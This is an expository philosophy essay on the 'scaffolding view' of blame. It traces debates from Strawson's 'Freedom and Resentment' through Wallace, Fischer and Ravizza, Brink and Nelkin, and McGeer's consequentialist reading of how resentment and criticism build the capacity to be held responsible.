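# The scaffolding view of blame: how resentment and criticism may build the capacity to be held responsible

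## Strawson's essay and the question it left open

The scaffolding view of blame is a theory of moral responsibility. It holds that when people resent a wrong, criticize the wrongdoer and later forgive him, they help to build and maintain the capacity that makes him a proper target of resentment. The philosopher Victoria McGeer named the view and worked out parts of it with Philip Pettit. The more usual view is that it is fair to blame someone only if he already has this capacity.

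Both views go back to P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture to the British Academy that turned many philosophers' attention from free will to the feelings people have when others treat them well or badly. Until then, as Shoemaker recounts in *Responsibility* (2020), most had assumed that a theory of free will would largely supply a theory of responsibility. No consensus followed Strawson's lecture. Shoemaker's partial list of theories of responsibility from the last sixty years runs from (a) to (z), and he recalls that he and three colleagues gave up on a book comparing the main positions, in part because the field has no agreed way of sorting them.

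An example from McGeer and Pettit helps to distinguish the ideas. A man involved in double-dealing lies to a friend when she asks him about it.

### Optimists and pessimists

Determinism is the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including human actions. Strawson says he does not know exactly what the thesis is, and he builds his argument so that he does not need to. If determinism is true, the lie was settled long before the friend asked her question, which raises the question of whether she can still blame him for it.

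Strawson's "optimists" think blame can be justified even if determinism is true. They point out that blame and punishment regulate behaviour in socially desirable ways, and that determinism doesn't change this. A liar who is scolded, for example, may be less likely to lie again. The "pessimists" reply that just punishment implies guilt, guilt implies responsibility, responsibility implies freedom, and freedom implies that determinism is false. Shoemaker treats the pessimists as libertarians, who believe that we do have this freedom, but Strawson's definition is looser. As the Open University's course on the essay notes, a pessimist claims only that blame has no justification if determinism is true, and someone who believes in determinism can accept that too and give up on blame.

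Strawson then has the two sides argue, which isolates what the optimist's account lacks. The optimist says that a person acts freely when nothing like compulsion, insanity or innate incapacity is present. These conditions matter, he adds, because blame generally fails to improve behaviour in such cases. The pessimist grants that this kind of freedom exists and is compatible with determinism. But he says the liar must really *deserve* the blame, which requires that he willed the lie in some further, genuinely free way. The optimist answers that people do decide things and often know what they are doing, and that this is also compatible with determinism. The pessimist then asks why freedom in this sense should justify blame. The optimist's only reason is still that blame works, and the pessimist objects that this is "not even the right sort of basis".

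The pessimist has reason to be bothered. If good effects were the whole case for scolding the liar, scolding an innocent man would be just as justified whenever it did as much good. An optimist can reply that in practice it rarely would, but that reply is still about effects, and the pessimist was asking what about the liar justifies scolding him.

### The reactive attitudes

Strawson's way out is to look first at people who are directly involved with one another, leaving punishment and moral condemnation for later because both allow a certain detachment. He starts from the commonplace that we care a great deal about the attitudes and intentions behind what others do to us. Someone who treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you may cause as much pain as someone who does it out of contempt, but only the second gives you reason for real resentment. Similarly, you owe gratitude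 for a benefit that someone meant you to have, but not for the same benefit when it is a side effect of their other plans.

Strawson calls such responses to goodwill, ill will or indifference *reactive attitudes*. Besides resentment and gratitude, he includes forgiveness, hurt feelings and the kind of love that two adults feel for each other. He also includes the attitudes of people other than the injured party. Indignation is resentment on somebody else's behalf, and guilt and remorse are what the wrongdoer may feel about himself. So the friend resents the lie, her brother is indignant when he hears of it, and the liar, ideally, feels guilty. Strawson thinks that these attitudes depend on one another. Someone who resented every slight to himself and felt nothing about slights to others would be a "moral solipsist", whom Strawson regards as barely conceivable.

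These attitudes all rest on a demand for some degree of goodwill from other people. How much we expect depends on the relationship (a friend owes you more candour than a stranger on a train does), and we are prone to resentment when it is missing. Strawson treats the demand and this proneness as the same thing, not as cause and effect: "The making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes." McGeer and many others build on this idea, because a demand needs a recipient who can understand it and act on it.

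### Excuses, exemptions and the two stances

Resentment is sometimes out of place. Strawson sorts the pleas people offer against it into two groups, which later philosophers call excuses and exemptions.

"He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative" are excuses. Suppose the liar kept quiet because his partners had threatened his family. Once the friend learns of the threat, she should resent the lie less or not at all. But the excuse applies only to this injury, so it gives her no reason to stop seeing him as someone she can resent, thank or argue with. If he forgets her birthday next week, she can be as cross with him as ever.

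"He's only a child" is a different kind of plea, an exemption. A three-year-old who lies about eating the biscuits has also deceived someone who trusts him, but no sensible adult resents him for it the way the friend resents the lie. The exemption concerns the child himself and would cover most of what he does, at least for now. Strawson puts severe mental illness in the same group.

When we exempt someone, we also change our stance toward him. In the *participant stance*, we deal with another person as a party to a relationship, someone to resent or thank. In the *objective stance*, we see him as someone to manage, treat or train. A nurse may fear, pity or even be fond of a delirious patient who swears at her, but she does not take offence or try to talk him out of his opinion of her. Strawson observes that we can fight or negotiate with such a person but cannot quarrel or reason with him.

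We can also take the objective stance towards ordinary adults, as an aid to policy, out of curiosity, or as a refuge from what Strawson calls "the strains of involvement". The friend could treat the liar simply as a problem, work out what motivates him, and never tell him anything important. Strawson doubts that anyone can keep this up for long with a normal person, and if she did, little of the friendship would remain.

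Philosophers now often distinguish the two kinds of plea by whether the person has a certain capacity. Someone with an excuse has the capacity but was hindered from using it on one occasion, while someone who is exempt lacks it. This does not quite match Strawson's own classification, which puts "He wasn't himself" and "He has been under very great strain recently" in the second group, as a minor subgroup. McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, counts someone who is "not herself" through uncontrollable anxiety among those who have an excuse. If the capacity is what matters, McGeer's classification seems better for such cases, because the strain passes and the person had the capacity all along.

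### Why determinism does not settle the matter

If determinism gave us a reason to drop the reactive attitudes, it would presumably do so through pleas like these. Strawson argues that determinism makes neither group of pleas apply to everyone. It does not imply that everyone who causes an injury was ignorant of it or had no acceptable alternative. He remarks that a world in which that was so would be the result of universal goodwill, not determinism. Nor can any coherent thesis imply that everyone is psychologically abnormal, since abnormality cannot be universal.

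He admits that this is a little too quick. We can sometimes look at normal people objectively, so perhaps a convinced determinist ought always to look at everyone that way. Strawson replies that such a life is "practically inconceivable" for human beings as they are, because our involvement in ordinary relationships is too deep for a theoretical conviction to end it. When we do take the objective stance towards someone deranged, we do so because he is incapable of ordinary relationships, not because we think that causes fix his behaviour and not ours. And if we could somehow choose to live without resentment and gratitude, it would be rational to decide by the gains and losses to human life, which the truth of determinism would not affect. It remains disputed whether these replies rest on a claim about human psychology or a point about concepts, as Pamela Hieronymi's book *Freedom, Resentment,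 and the Metaphysics of Morals* shows.

A pessimist may well object that people's inability to stop resenting one another does not show that anybody deserves resentment. Strawson replies that questions of justification arise inside the practice. The friend can ask whether her resentment is fair, given the threat she had not heard about, but the framework of attitudes as a whole "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". This answers the demand for a special metaphysical freedom more convincingly than it answers the worry about desert. McGeer still treats real desert as a test that any theory of responsibility has to pass, and she thinks Strawson did too.

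Strawson fills the gap in the optimist's story with the attitudes themselves. The optimist describes blame and punishment as instruments of policy, which is how they look from the objective stance, and the pessimist rightly recoils. "Our practices do not merely exploit our natures, they express them," Strawson writes. He does not deny that blame regulates behaviour, but he thinks we will misunderstand *how* it does so if we forget that people who blame usually mean it. Readers disagree about how much of the optimist's view survives this, and McGeer (2014) even calls the position she finds in him "avowedly consequentialist", meaning that it justifies blame at least partly by its results.

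### Finding the capacity or helping to make it

"Responsible" has two senses here. A person can be *to blame* for a particular act, as the liar is if there was no threat or other excuse. A person can also be *fit to be held responsible*, which means having whatever it takes in general to be a proper target of praise and blame. The liar under threat is fit but not to blame. The three-year-old is not yet fit, so the question of whether he is to blame for his fib hardly arises.

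Many philosophers accept that a person is responsible for something if and only if it would be appropriate to hold him responsible for it. They disagree about whether blame is appropriate because the person is responsible or, as "response-dependent" theories have it, the person is responsible because blame is appropriate. Carty (2025), in *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility*, notes that Strawson never argues explicitly for the response-dependent view, though its defenders take him as their model. McGeer presses a similar question about fitness, asking why studying how we react to people should show what a responsible agent is.

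Strawson says more about the people who are unfit to be held responsible than about the capacity that makes the rest of us fit. He describes the people he exempts as incapable, in some or all respects, of ordinary relationships, and adds little more. Many of his successors identify the capacity as *reasons-responsiveness*, the ability to recognize the reasons that bear on a choice and to act on them. Someone who lies to a friend has this ability if he can see that her trust is a reason not to lie and can act on that reason, even though this time he did not.

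Strawson comes closest to addressing where this capacity comes from, and what blame has to do with it, when he discusses children. He points out that parents can take neither stance in its pure form towards a young child, because the child is still becoming capable of the full range of human attitudes. Their treatment of him is a compromise that keeps shifting in one direction. "Rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances," he writes. Carty takes from this passage the idea that children gradually emerge as partly responsible agents. Strawson does not say whether the rehearsals help to bring about the performance. A mother who tells her four-year-old that he has hurt his sister and ought to be sorry may be responding, a little early, to a capacity that is growing anyway, or her telling him may be part of what makes it grow.

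The same question applies to the adult liar, whose friend tells him, "You could have told me the truth." On the more usual view, her resentment is fair if he already had the capacity to respond to the reasons for honesty when he lied. On McGeer's view, her resentment, followed perhaps by his shame and her forgiveness, helps maintain that capacity, and to be a fit target he need only be someone whom such responses can make more sensitive to those reasons. The two views disagree about what must already be true of the liar for his friend's resentment to be fair. Evidence that blame improves people would not by itself decide between them, because blame might well both respond to a capacity and strengthen it.

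## The view that blame presupposes a capacity already in place

Suppose that the man who lied to his friend had suffered a stroke a few months earlier and could no longer grasp that other people rely on what he tells them. The lie would harm her just as much, but once she knew about the stroke, she would probably think it unfair to go on resenting him. Philosophers who think that blame presupposes a capacity accept such judgments. On their view, resenting him is unfair because, when he lied, he lacked a capacity that a fair target of resentment must have.

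### Why blaming the incapable seems unfair

R. Jay Wallace (1994) bases his book *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* on this thought. He argues that people are responsible insofar as it is fair to hold them responsible, and that to hold someone responsible is to be subject to resentment, indignation or guilt in dealing with them. In a review of the book, John Martin Fischer (1996) explains that Wallace groups these three emotions, a much shorter list than Strawson's, because he thinks each involves a belief that someone has breached a moral demand. Wallace doesn't require anyone to feel the emotion every time. Someone who is too tired to resent a friend for lying still holds him responsible if she believes that resentment would be appropriate.

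The argument is roughly that holding someone to a moral demand exposes him to something unwelcome if he breaches it, such as reproach or the end of a friendship. This is unfair if he could not understand the demand or could not control his behaviour accordingly. So a fair target needs the powers to grasp and apply moral reasons and to act on them, which Wallace calls the powers of "reflective self-control".

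Wallace is arguing against incompatibilists, who think that responsibility and determinism cannot both be true. Garrath Williams (2017), in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*, points out that a worry about fairness often motivates them. If earlier causes settled that the man would lie, he had no opportunity to avoid his friend's resentment, so resenting him seems unfair. Wallace accepts that people need such an opportunity, but he thinks ordinary adults have it simply by having the powers of reflective self-control.

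Wallace defends this view by looking at when we withhold blame. On his account, an excuse shows that someone did not intentionally do anything wrong. For instance, you may have dropped a valuable vase because you had to catch a man fainting towards the fireplace. An exemption shows that someone lacks the powers of reflective self-control. Neither explanation involves determinism, so Wallace agrees with Strawson that determinism neither excuses nor exempts everyone. He adds an account of what exempt people lack, which Strawson left vague.

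Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, think philosophers pay too much attention to capacities and too little to the situations people are in. They borrow from criminal law the idea that blame and punishment presuppose a *fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing*, which requires both normative competence and situational control. Normative competence combines a cognitive capacity (recognizing what one ought to do) with a volitional capacity (doing it), which they treat as equally important. If the liar's business partners had threatened his family, he would have lacked situational control despite being competent. After a stroke of the kind described above, he would lack normative competence even in a calm situation. In either case, he would not have had a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. This version has the advantage of explaining both excuses and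 exemptions with a single idea, where Wallace needs separate explanations.

Brink and Nelkin claim that *accountability*, the sort of responsibility that makes resentment and sanctions appropriate, presupposes a capacity. They do not claim this of every hostile reaction. They allow that someone may be momentarily angry with a very young child who breaks a treasured keepsake, and that hard feelings may remain towards a person whose malice comes from serious mental illness.

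### Whether resentment is the kind of thing that can be unfair

The fairness argument treats blame as a burden that one person imposes on another. Hieronymi (2019), in *Agency and Responsibility*, thinks this is a mistake about resentment. People choose to impose fines, but they do not adopt resentment at will, and she thinks that in this respect being resented is more like having a hangover than being fined. She adds that the comparison is limited, because we can ask people to justify their resentment. If resentment is not a sanction, it does not obviously need the prior opportunity that makes a sanction fair.

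She also doubts that moral demands apply only to people who can meet them. Many people reach adulthood selfish, petty or ruthless because their moral development went wrong, but they are still subject to the same demand to be considerate. Williams argues that a theory that ties responsibility to ability may excuse the people we most need to hold responsible, since people who are less able to act well will presumably act badly more often. For example, a man's failure to respond to any argument against his racism may be a particularly deep vice rather than an excuse.

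These objections seem to limit the fairness argument rather than defeat it. Hieronymi herself says that it seems unfair to penalize someone who had no adequate opportunity to avoid a violation, and she grants that people often use resentment as a penalty. Brink and Nelkin count open reproach as a sanction. So the argument looks strong when applied to what the friend says to the liar, or to her decision to drop him, and weaker when applied to feelings she keeps to herself. Wallace could also say that most selfish adults can see why they should be considerate but do not bother. How many adults cannot see this is partly an empirical question.

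### Blame as moral address

A second argument for the same view does not depend on treating blame as a burden. In a 1987 essay, Gary Watson developed Strawson's remark about demands into the idea that blame is a form of *moral address*, a demand put to someone who can understand it. A father who tells his newborn daughter that her crying is inconsiderate is making a demand of someone who cannot understand it. The demand is misplaced even though it is hardly unfair to her, since words she cannot follow are no burden to her.

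McGeer finds this account of blame attractive and lists several reasons why others do. It fits how resentment feels, which is something like objecting to how another person has treated you. It explains why resentment belongs in some relationships and not others, because only some relationships depend on people responding to each other's demands. And it identifies what responsible agents have in common, which is the capacity to understand such demands and live up to them.

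But someone can understand a demand without being able to meet it, as a man with no money can understand a demand for repayment. If blame requires only an addressee, understanding might be enough. The further requirement that the addressee must have been able to comply rests on something like Wallace's concern with fairness.

The two arguments also differ about when the capacity is needed. The fairness argument requires that the liar had it *when he lied*, because it concerns whether he could have avoided the wrong. The address argument requires that he has it *when his friend blames him*, because it concerns whether he can take in what she is saying. Most adults have the capacity at both times, but the difference matters for someone who loses it after the act or gains it later. A man who has a stroke the day after lying may have been to blame for the lie, but there is little point in reproaching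 him for it now. Philosophers who accept both arguments can say that he deserves a reproach that would no longer be useful. McGeer starts from the idea of address but concludes that less is required at the time of the act, so a defender of the more usual view also needs the fairness argument.

### What it means to have a capacity one did not use

How can anyone tell a capacity that the liar had and failed to use from one he never had?

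The usual answer treats the capacity as a disposition, and the standard example of a disposition is fragility. A glass is fragile if and only if its structure would make it shatter under a range of characteristic conditions, such as being dropped, struck or thrown. A glass that sits untouched in a cupboard can still be fragile, and so can one that survives a fall onto a stone floor, if most such falls would have broken it. Similarly, a person is reasons-responsive if and only if her psychological make-up would lead her to register the reasons before her and act on them under a fairly open-ended range of conditions. McGeer associates this approach with the "new dispositionalists", including Michael Smith and Kadri Vihvelin.

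To decide whether someone is to blame for a particular lie, we need a version of this test for that occasion. We keep the reasons the liar had and the absence of any excuse fixed, and vary other details. His friend might have asked him on a different day, by telephone, or in slightly different words. If in most of these situations he would have seen that her trust was a reason to tell the truth, and would have told it, then he had the capacity when he lied. If he would have lied in nearly all of them, he lacked it. We keep the absence of an excuse fixed because an excuse can prevent someone from using the capacity without removing it.

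Compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if determinism is true, have good reason to like this analysis. It does not require that the man could have told the truth given exactly the same past and laws of nature, because every situation it compares differs from the actual one in some detail. On this analysis, he also had the capacity before his friend said anything.

The analysis also helps with a gap in Wallace's theory. Wallace requires only a *generic* capacity, the general power to respond to moral reasons. Incompatibilists object that a general power is no use to someone who could not exercise it on the occasion in question. Part of Wallace's reply is that when we ordinarily say someone can do something, such as speak a second language, we are not talking about whether causes settled what she did. That seems right as far as it goes, but Williams is not fully satisfied,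 and Wallace concedes that he "largely takes for granted the notion of a general power". McGeer and Pettit think that blame needs a *specific* capacity, the ability to respond to moral reasons in the situation the agent was actually in, with nothing blocking its use. The test with varied details is a way to explain what having this specific capacity involves.

A harder problem is deciding which situations count as similar. Williams gives the example of people who behave decently for as long as they live under decent institutions, and who betray or kill their neighbours once a tyranny takes over. If the comparison includes many ordinary days in peacetime, these people had the capacity to refuse. If it includes only days under the tyranny, many of them may not have had it. With glasses we more or less agree on what an ordinary fall is. With people, the choice of range can settle the verdict,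 and nothing in the analysis itself tells us how to choose. (McGeer and Pettit have a different objection, that on this analysis a failure to use the capacity comes out as bad luck.)

Williams also argues from such cases that if people can track moral reasons partly because others stand ready to reproach them, that ability cannot independently justify reproach. This does not follow if the point is only about where the ability came from. It is fair to expect a woman who speaks French to understand a French road sign, even if she learned the language because her teachers kept correcting her. The argument is stronger if the ability would fade without continued correction, since reproach would then help maintain the ability that is supposed to justify it. Even so, someone can have an ability at a given time that he would lose if everyone neglected him for ten years, and the fairness argument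 may require only that he has it at that time.

### Fischer and Ravizza's version

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, also make responsibility depend on responsiveness to reasons, but they apply the test to the mechanism that produced the action, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible urge, rather than to the whole person. An agent has what they call guidance control if this mechanism is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A moderately responsive mechanism need not respond every time, but responding in a few odd cases is not enough.

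The reason for the change is a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt made famous. In one version, a scientist secretly monitors the liar's brain and will make him lie if he shows any sign of telling the truth. The man decides to lie on his own, so the scientist does nothing. With the scientist present, the man would lie in every similar situation, so he seems to lack the capacity. But his deliberation may well respond to different reasons when it runs without interference. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that he can be responsible even though he could not have done anything else.

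They also disagree with Wallace about whether responsibility for an action depends on its history. In his review, Fischer imagines that someone electronically implants a new value in a man's brain, along with a short-term disinclination to think about it, and that the man then acts wrongly because of it. Wallace holds that implanting a motive does not by itself undermine responsibility any more than television or peer pressure does, unless it also disables the man's powers of reflective self-control. Fischer replies that those powers may be intact here, since the device changes only what they operate on. The man makes a morally objectionable choice, but he does not seem responsible for it, at least in the short term. Fischer concludes that an action must have the right kind of history for the person to be responsible for it. Williams distrusts arguments from such fanciful cases, with some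 reason. Any theory that makes responsibility depend on history also still has to explain why a device in the brain is worse than an upbringing that instils the same value.

### Fashionable or red

McGeer includes views like these in a classification of theories that Strawson inspired. She asks whether responsible agents share a feature that does not depend on a community's norms, and explains the two standard answers by comparing responsibility with fashion and with colour.

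On the *Conventionalist View*, a responsible agent is anyone who has whatever the community's norms require of a proper target of blame and praise. Being responsible is like being fashionable. Fashionable clothes have real properties that you can learn to spot, and one person can be wrong about them, but the people who set the norm cannot all be mistaken about what meets it. McGeer imagines putting on a polyester shirt, Bermuda shorts and white knee-socks, believing that her stylish neighbour will be envious. But if the neighbour edits *Vogue* and decides with her colleagues that they like the socks, then the socks are fashionable.

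The Conventionalist View implies that a whole community cannot be wrong about who is responsible. McGeer tests this against a sixteenth-century case in which the rats of Autun, in France, were accused of stealing grain. Their lawyer, Barthélemy Chassenée, won without questioning whether rats were suitable defendants. If the norms of the time counted rats as fit targets of blame, then on the Conventionalist View they were fit targets. Most of us would call the trial a farce. A Conventionalist can answer that this reaction only shows how deeply we have absorbed our own norms. That answer is consistent, but it implies that someone in Autun who insisted that rats cannot be guilty would have been proposing a new norm rather than correcting an error about rats.

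On the *Indicative View*, being responsible is more like being red. Red things interest us because of the eyes we have, and a dog, with different colour vision, would not pick them out as we do. But on the account of colour that McGeer assumes, the surface property that makes a tomato look red to us is there whether or not anyone looks. Everyone could misjudge the colour of some objects, for instance because nobody yet knew that a certain kind of light was misleading, and scientists could correct them. Similarly, resentment and gratitude may be our normal way of detecting a capacity that people have anyway. A whole community can then be wrong about who is responsible, as the people of Autun were if they thought rats fit for trial, and learning more about the capacity can give us reason to change whom we blame. But if we ended up tracking a property quite unlike the one our ordinary responses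 usually pick out, McGeer thinks we might no longer be talking about responsibility.

McGeer counts the reasons-responsive theories, including Wallace's and Fischer and Ravizza's, as versions of the Indicative View. Brink and Nelkin also fit this view, since they treat the reactive attitudes as evidence of responsibility and not as what makes people responsible. The labels are McGeer's own, though, and she admits that individual philosophers often waver between the views. She is "tempted" to call Wallace an Indicativist. Brink and Nelkin take him to explain being responsible by the appropriateness of blame, though they think other parts of his theory fit their own realist view better. Williams notes that Wallace starts from how we ought to treat one another and does not assume a metaphysical fact that settles it. Still, Wallace can say that a community is unfair when it blames people who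 lack the relevant powers, even if its norms allow it, so he seems to agree with the Indicativists that everyone could be wrong about whom to blame.

David Shoemaker fits neither label well. As Carty explains, Shoemaker compares being blameworthy with being funny. A joke is funny because it merits amusement, and a person is blameworthy because he merits anger. No further property unites all funny things or all blameworthy people. Yet people can laugh at things that do not merit amusement, so a community could presumably be angry with the wrong people too. McGeer suspects that this view is either mysterious or conventionalism under another name. Shoemaker could reply that she has left out a position, on which a whole community can be wrong about whom to blame even though blameworthy people have nothing in common except meriting anger.

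## McGeer's reading of Strawson

McGeer believes that Strawson's essay already contains the main idea of the scaffolding view. In *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism* (2014), she finds three strands in Strawson's defence of responsibility. As a naturalist, he refuses to let metaphysical doubts override natural human attitudes. As a pragmatist, he starts from how people hold one another responsible in everyday life. Most readers recognize these two strands. The third is consequentialism, and McGeer admits that hers is a minority reading, since Watson, Wallace and many other commentators take Strawson to reject it. But she thinks his position needs all three strands, and that critics find it incomplete because they have overlooked the third.

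Strawson wrote little else that could settle the dispute. De Mesel and Cuypers (2024) point out in *Strawson's Account of Morality and Its Implications for Central Themes* that Strawson wrote in his intellectual autobiography that two papers contain all he had to say in ethics. *Freedom and Resentment* is one of them. The dispute therefore depends on a handful of passages, most in the last few pages of that essay.

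### Justifying a practice and justifying an act within it

If asked why she resents the man, the friend will say that she trusted him and that he lied to her without an excuse. A good explanation of why human beings resent and forgive one another at all might mention benefits she never considered.

McGeer's reading depends on keeping these questions apart. She thinks Strawson sides with the optimist about the practice, whose "ultimate or external rationale" is that it regulates behaviour, but with the pessimist about the friend's resentment. That resentment is justified because the liar wronged the friend and has the capacity to respond to the demand she is making of him.

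This gives the optimist a better reply to the objection that good effects would justify scolding an innocent man. The norms of the practice allow blaming people only for wrongs they have done. The benefits are a reason to have a practice with those norms, but they don't permit anyone to break the norms in a particular case. A critic can still ask why we shouldn't change the norms if allowing a few scapegoats would make people behave better.

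### Serving a purpose without aiming at it

Strawson insists that people who blame usually mean it and are not calculating what their blame will achieve. McGeer uses *indirect consequentialism* to combine this with a forward-looking rationale for blame. On this view, results determine which acts are right, but people often get better results by not deliberating about results. Henry Sidgwick noticed in 1874 that people might best promote the general happiness by acting from other motives.

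Her main example is friendship. Friendships make the world better, but someone who helped her friends only after working out the overall benefit would not be much of a friend. So a consequentialist has reason to think like a friend. But if she never steps back, loyalty may lead her to do something terrible, and if she constantly checks the results, she is no longer thinking like a friend. Pettit's solution is to let circumstances warn her, like a red light, when she needs to step back. She would help a friend move to a new apartment without a second thought, but a request to help move a body would make her consider the consequences.

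McGeer treats Strawson's exemptions as red lights of this kind. The friend simply resents the lie. If the liar were delusional, his behaviour would probably show it, and she would stop resenting him and think about how to manage him.

The comparison is imperfect. An indirect consequentialist wants a warning whenever blame will fail to achieve its purpose, but exemptions cover only the narrower case of people who cannot take part in ordinary relationships. Some capable people get worse when others reproach them, and none of the pleas Strawson lists gives the friend a reason to stop resenting a liar of that sort. McGeer could reply that a rough warning is good enough if it works in most cases.

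McGeer denies that people must hide the purpose of blame from themselves. Someone who argues with you usually wants to change your mind, and may rightly keep that aim in mind. But they would be wrong to think it entitled them to use any means, such as a drug or a blow to the head. For McGeer, the aim of blame likewise includes the means. Blame aims to regulate behaviour through people answering one another's demands, so better behaviour achieved by punishing scapegoats would not count.

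A resentful person does want a response from the person they resent. Strawson says that to ask for forgiveness is partly to acknowledge that one's attitude was a proper object of resentment and partly to repudiate that attitude, and that to forgive is to accept the repudiation. McGeer extends this to reactive attitudes generally, which she thinks normally belong to an exchange in which each attitude calls for a response. The friend's resentment tends to last until the liar responds, perhaps by apologizing, and then she can forgive him. He may instead snap back that she had no right to ask. McGeer counts even this as evidence that he is a fit target for resentment, because it shows he knows she is judging him and cares enough to dispute it. She calls this readiness to answer attitudes with attitudes *co-reactivity*, and she thinks such exchanges develop people's capacities as moral agents.

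The friend can want an apology without thinking about whether the liar will become a better person. McGeer can therefore call resentment forward-looking and still agree with Strawson that it is not a tool.

### What the optimist gets right

McGeer's best evidence is Strawson's closing paragraph, where Strawson writes that if we "radically" modify the optimist's view, it "is the right one". He says it is "far from wrong" to emphasize how our moral practices regulate behaviour, and that if some of our beliefs about their efficacy prove false, "we may have good reason for dropping or modifying those practices". Strawson also accuses the optimist of "a one-eyed utilitarianism". McGeer takes this to mean that the optimist should remain a utilitarian but consider what he has overlooked.

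Most of the passages in Strawson that look hostile to consequentialism are less hostile than they seem. The complaint that efficacy is not even the right sort of basis for blame comes from the pessimist in his imagined debate. In his own voice, Strawson agrees with the pessimist that an account in terms of "social utility alone" misses something vital, but the word "alone" leaves room for utility as part of the account. He even says that all of us, "savage or civilized", have some belief in the utility of condemnation and punishment.

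Stephen Darwall nevertheless takes Strawson to hold that good consequences are the wrong kind of reason to justify our practices of punishing people and holding them responsible. If someone paid the friend to resent the liar, for example, the money would not make her resentment any more appropriate. Miller (2014), in *"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism*, replies that Strawson holds this thesis only in a qualified way and is not the unequivocal critic of consequentialism that Darwall describes. Miller and McGeer seem right about this. The bribe example shows that benefits can be irrelevant to whether one person's resentment is appropriate, but they may still be relevant to whether the practice is justified.

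But the closing paragraph supports less than McGeer takes from it. McGeer reads it as a test for our moral attitudes as well as our practices, so that we ought to drop or modify resentment itself if it did not help to regulate behaviour. Strawson is discussing practices that *express* those attitudes, and he allows that we may be wrong about the efficacy of *some* of them. If a society learned that public shaming makes offenders worse, it might have reason to stop the shaming, but it would not follow that people there had reason to stop feeling indignant.

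### Whether the practice as a whole needs justifying

The hardest passage for McGeer is Strawson's claim that the framework of attitudes "neither calls for, nor permits" an external justification. Benjamin De Mesel (2018), in *Are Our Moral Responsibility Practices Justified?*, takes this claim at face value. He explains that someone who asks "Why do we resent people?" seeks an external justification, while someone who asks "Why do you resent her?" seeks an internal one. McGeer draws a similar distinction, but De Mesel thinks Strawson rejects the external question. On his reading, the optimist and the pessimist both make the mistake of trying to justify the whole practice, the optimist by its usefulness and the pessimist by metaphysical facts about freedom.

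De Mesel is replying to D. Justin Coates, who finds a different argument in the essay. According to Coates, our ordinary relationships are legitimate and would be impossible if we did not hold one another responsible, so holding one another responsible is legitimate too. De Mesel accepts that relationships depend on this practice. But he compares relationships to the things that Wittgenstein, in *On Certainty*, places beyond justification because all our questioning takes them for granted. If relationships can be neither justified nor unjustified, it follows at most that the same is true of holding one another responsible.

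His evidence comes largely from Strawson's later book *Scepticism and Naturalism*, in which Strawson repeatedly quotes *On Certainty* and prefers to bypass the sceptic rather than try to answer him. Further support comes from a footnote in the 1962 lecture, where Strawson compares the reactive attitudes with induction, the habit of forming beliefs about the unobserved from what we have observed. He calls our commitment to induction "original, natural, non-rational (not irrational)" and says that we can still use reason to refine our standards for it. For example, a forecaster can check whether a particular prediction is sound without first proving that the future will resemble the past.

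A pessimist might respond by granting that the practice needs no justification but objecting to each act of blame separately, on the ground that determinism is true. De Mesel answers that an objection which is the same in every case is really an external one "cut into ready-made pieces". This seems too quick, because the objection that nobody can do magic applies equally to every accusation of witchcraft and is a good objection to each. De Mesel could add, with Strawson, that people were able to give up accusing one another of witchcraft but could not give up ordinary relationships. His answer would then depend on how deep our commitment to relationships goes, and not just on the objection being general.

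Hieronymi also thinks that both sides want a justification that our practices do not require. In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, she argues that Strawson's argument rests on a picture of moral demands and relationships that is naturalistic without being reductionistic. On her reading, neither our psychological inability to abandon the attitudes nor a point about concepts is the whole argument. If she is right, his position may not need the support that McGeer wants to restore.

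McGeer objects that Strawson would then have no standard for reform. He says our attitudes are open to "modification", and she argues that we need a way to compare the alternatives. She proposes asking how well they develop people's moral understanding, which she thinks could guide debates about criminal justice. The proposal is reasonable, but reform does not obviously require a consequentialist standard. People who learn that an illness caused a colleague's outbursts may stop blaming him because blaming him would be unfair, and fairness is a standard they already use when they blame.

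McGeer also relies on Strawson's remark that if we could choose whether to keep the reactive attitudes, it would be rational to decide by the gains and losses to human life. This sounds like a consequentialist test, but Strawson introduces it as a choice we cannot have, and the gains he mentions, the enrichment of human life, go well beyond regulated behaviour. McGeer accepts this broader good and calls it "human flourishing". She thinks it sounds strange to ask whether our relationships are really good for us once we picture a life without them. Her view is therefore closer to De Mesel's than their labels suggest, since she thinks the question has an obvious answer and he thinks it is idle. De Mesel also allows that Strawson does give a justification, if a justification is merely an explanation that silences doubt.

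De Mesel's reading is also hard to reconcile with the closing paragraph. He describes modified optimism as the view that determinism does not threaten our practices, but Strawson makes a point of endorsing what the optimist says about efficacy. The text probably best fits a reading between the two, on which usefulness can count for or against particular practices, such as a form of punishment, but the framework of attitudes does not depend on it.

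*Optimism About Moral Responsibility*, a paper in *Philosophers' Imprint*, takes Strawson's stated view to be only that the optimist's story leaves out the reactive attitudes. It fills this gap by arguing that our practices as a whole are justified both because they regulate behaviour and because they make relationships possible. A philosopher can think that Strawson should have gone further, and this may be a good theory, but it seems to offer the framework the kind of support that Strawson says it does not permit.

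### Whether holding people responsible makes them responsible

Watson's response-dependent reading raises a different question. De Mesel and Heyndels note in *The Facts and Practices of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers who follow Strawson often claim that our practices fix the facts about who is responsible.

McGeer agrees with Watson that reactive attitudes address demands to people who can understand them. But Watson reads Strawson as saying more that the attitudes help to define responsibility, as the rules of chess define checkmate, while McGeer reads him as saying more that they help people to become responsible, as a coach helps people to play chess well. Both could be right, since the attitudes might play both roles.

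Strawson's treatment of exemptions doesn't fit neatly with the view that our practice of holding people responsible determines who is responsible. He says that we take the objective stance towards a deranged person *because* he is incapable of ordinary relationships, and this incapacity seems to exist before anyone reacts to him. McGeer follows Strawson here in her 2014 paper, arguing that since people are reasonably good at telling who is fit to be held responsible, fitness cannot consist in a hidden metaphysical freedom. Her argument is close to the Indicative View, which she later criticizes.

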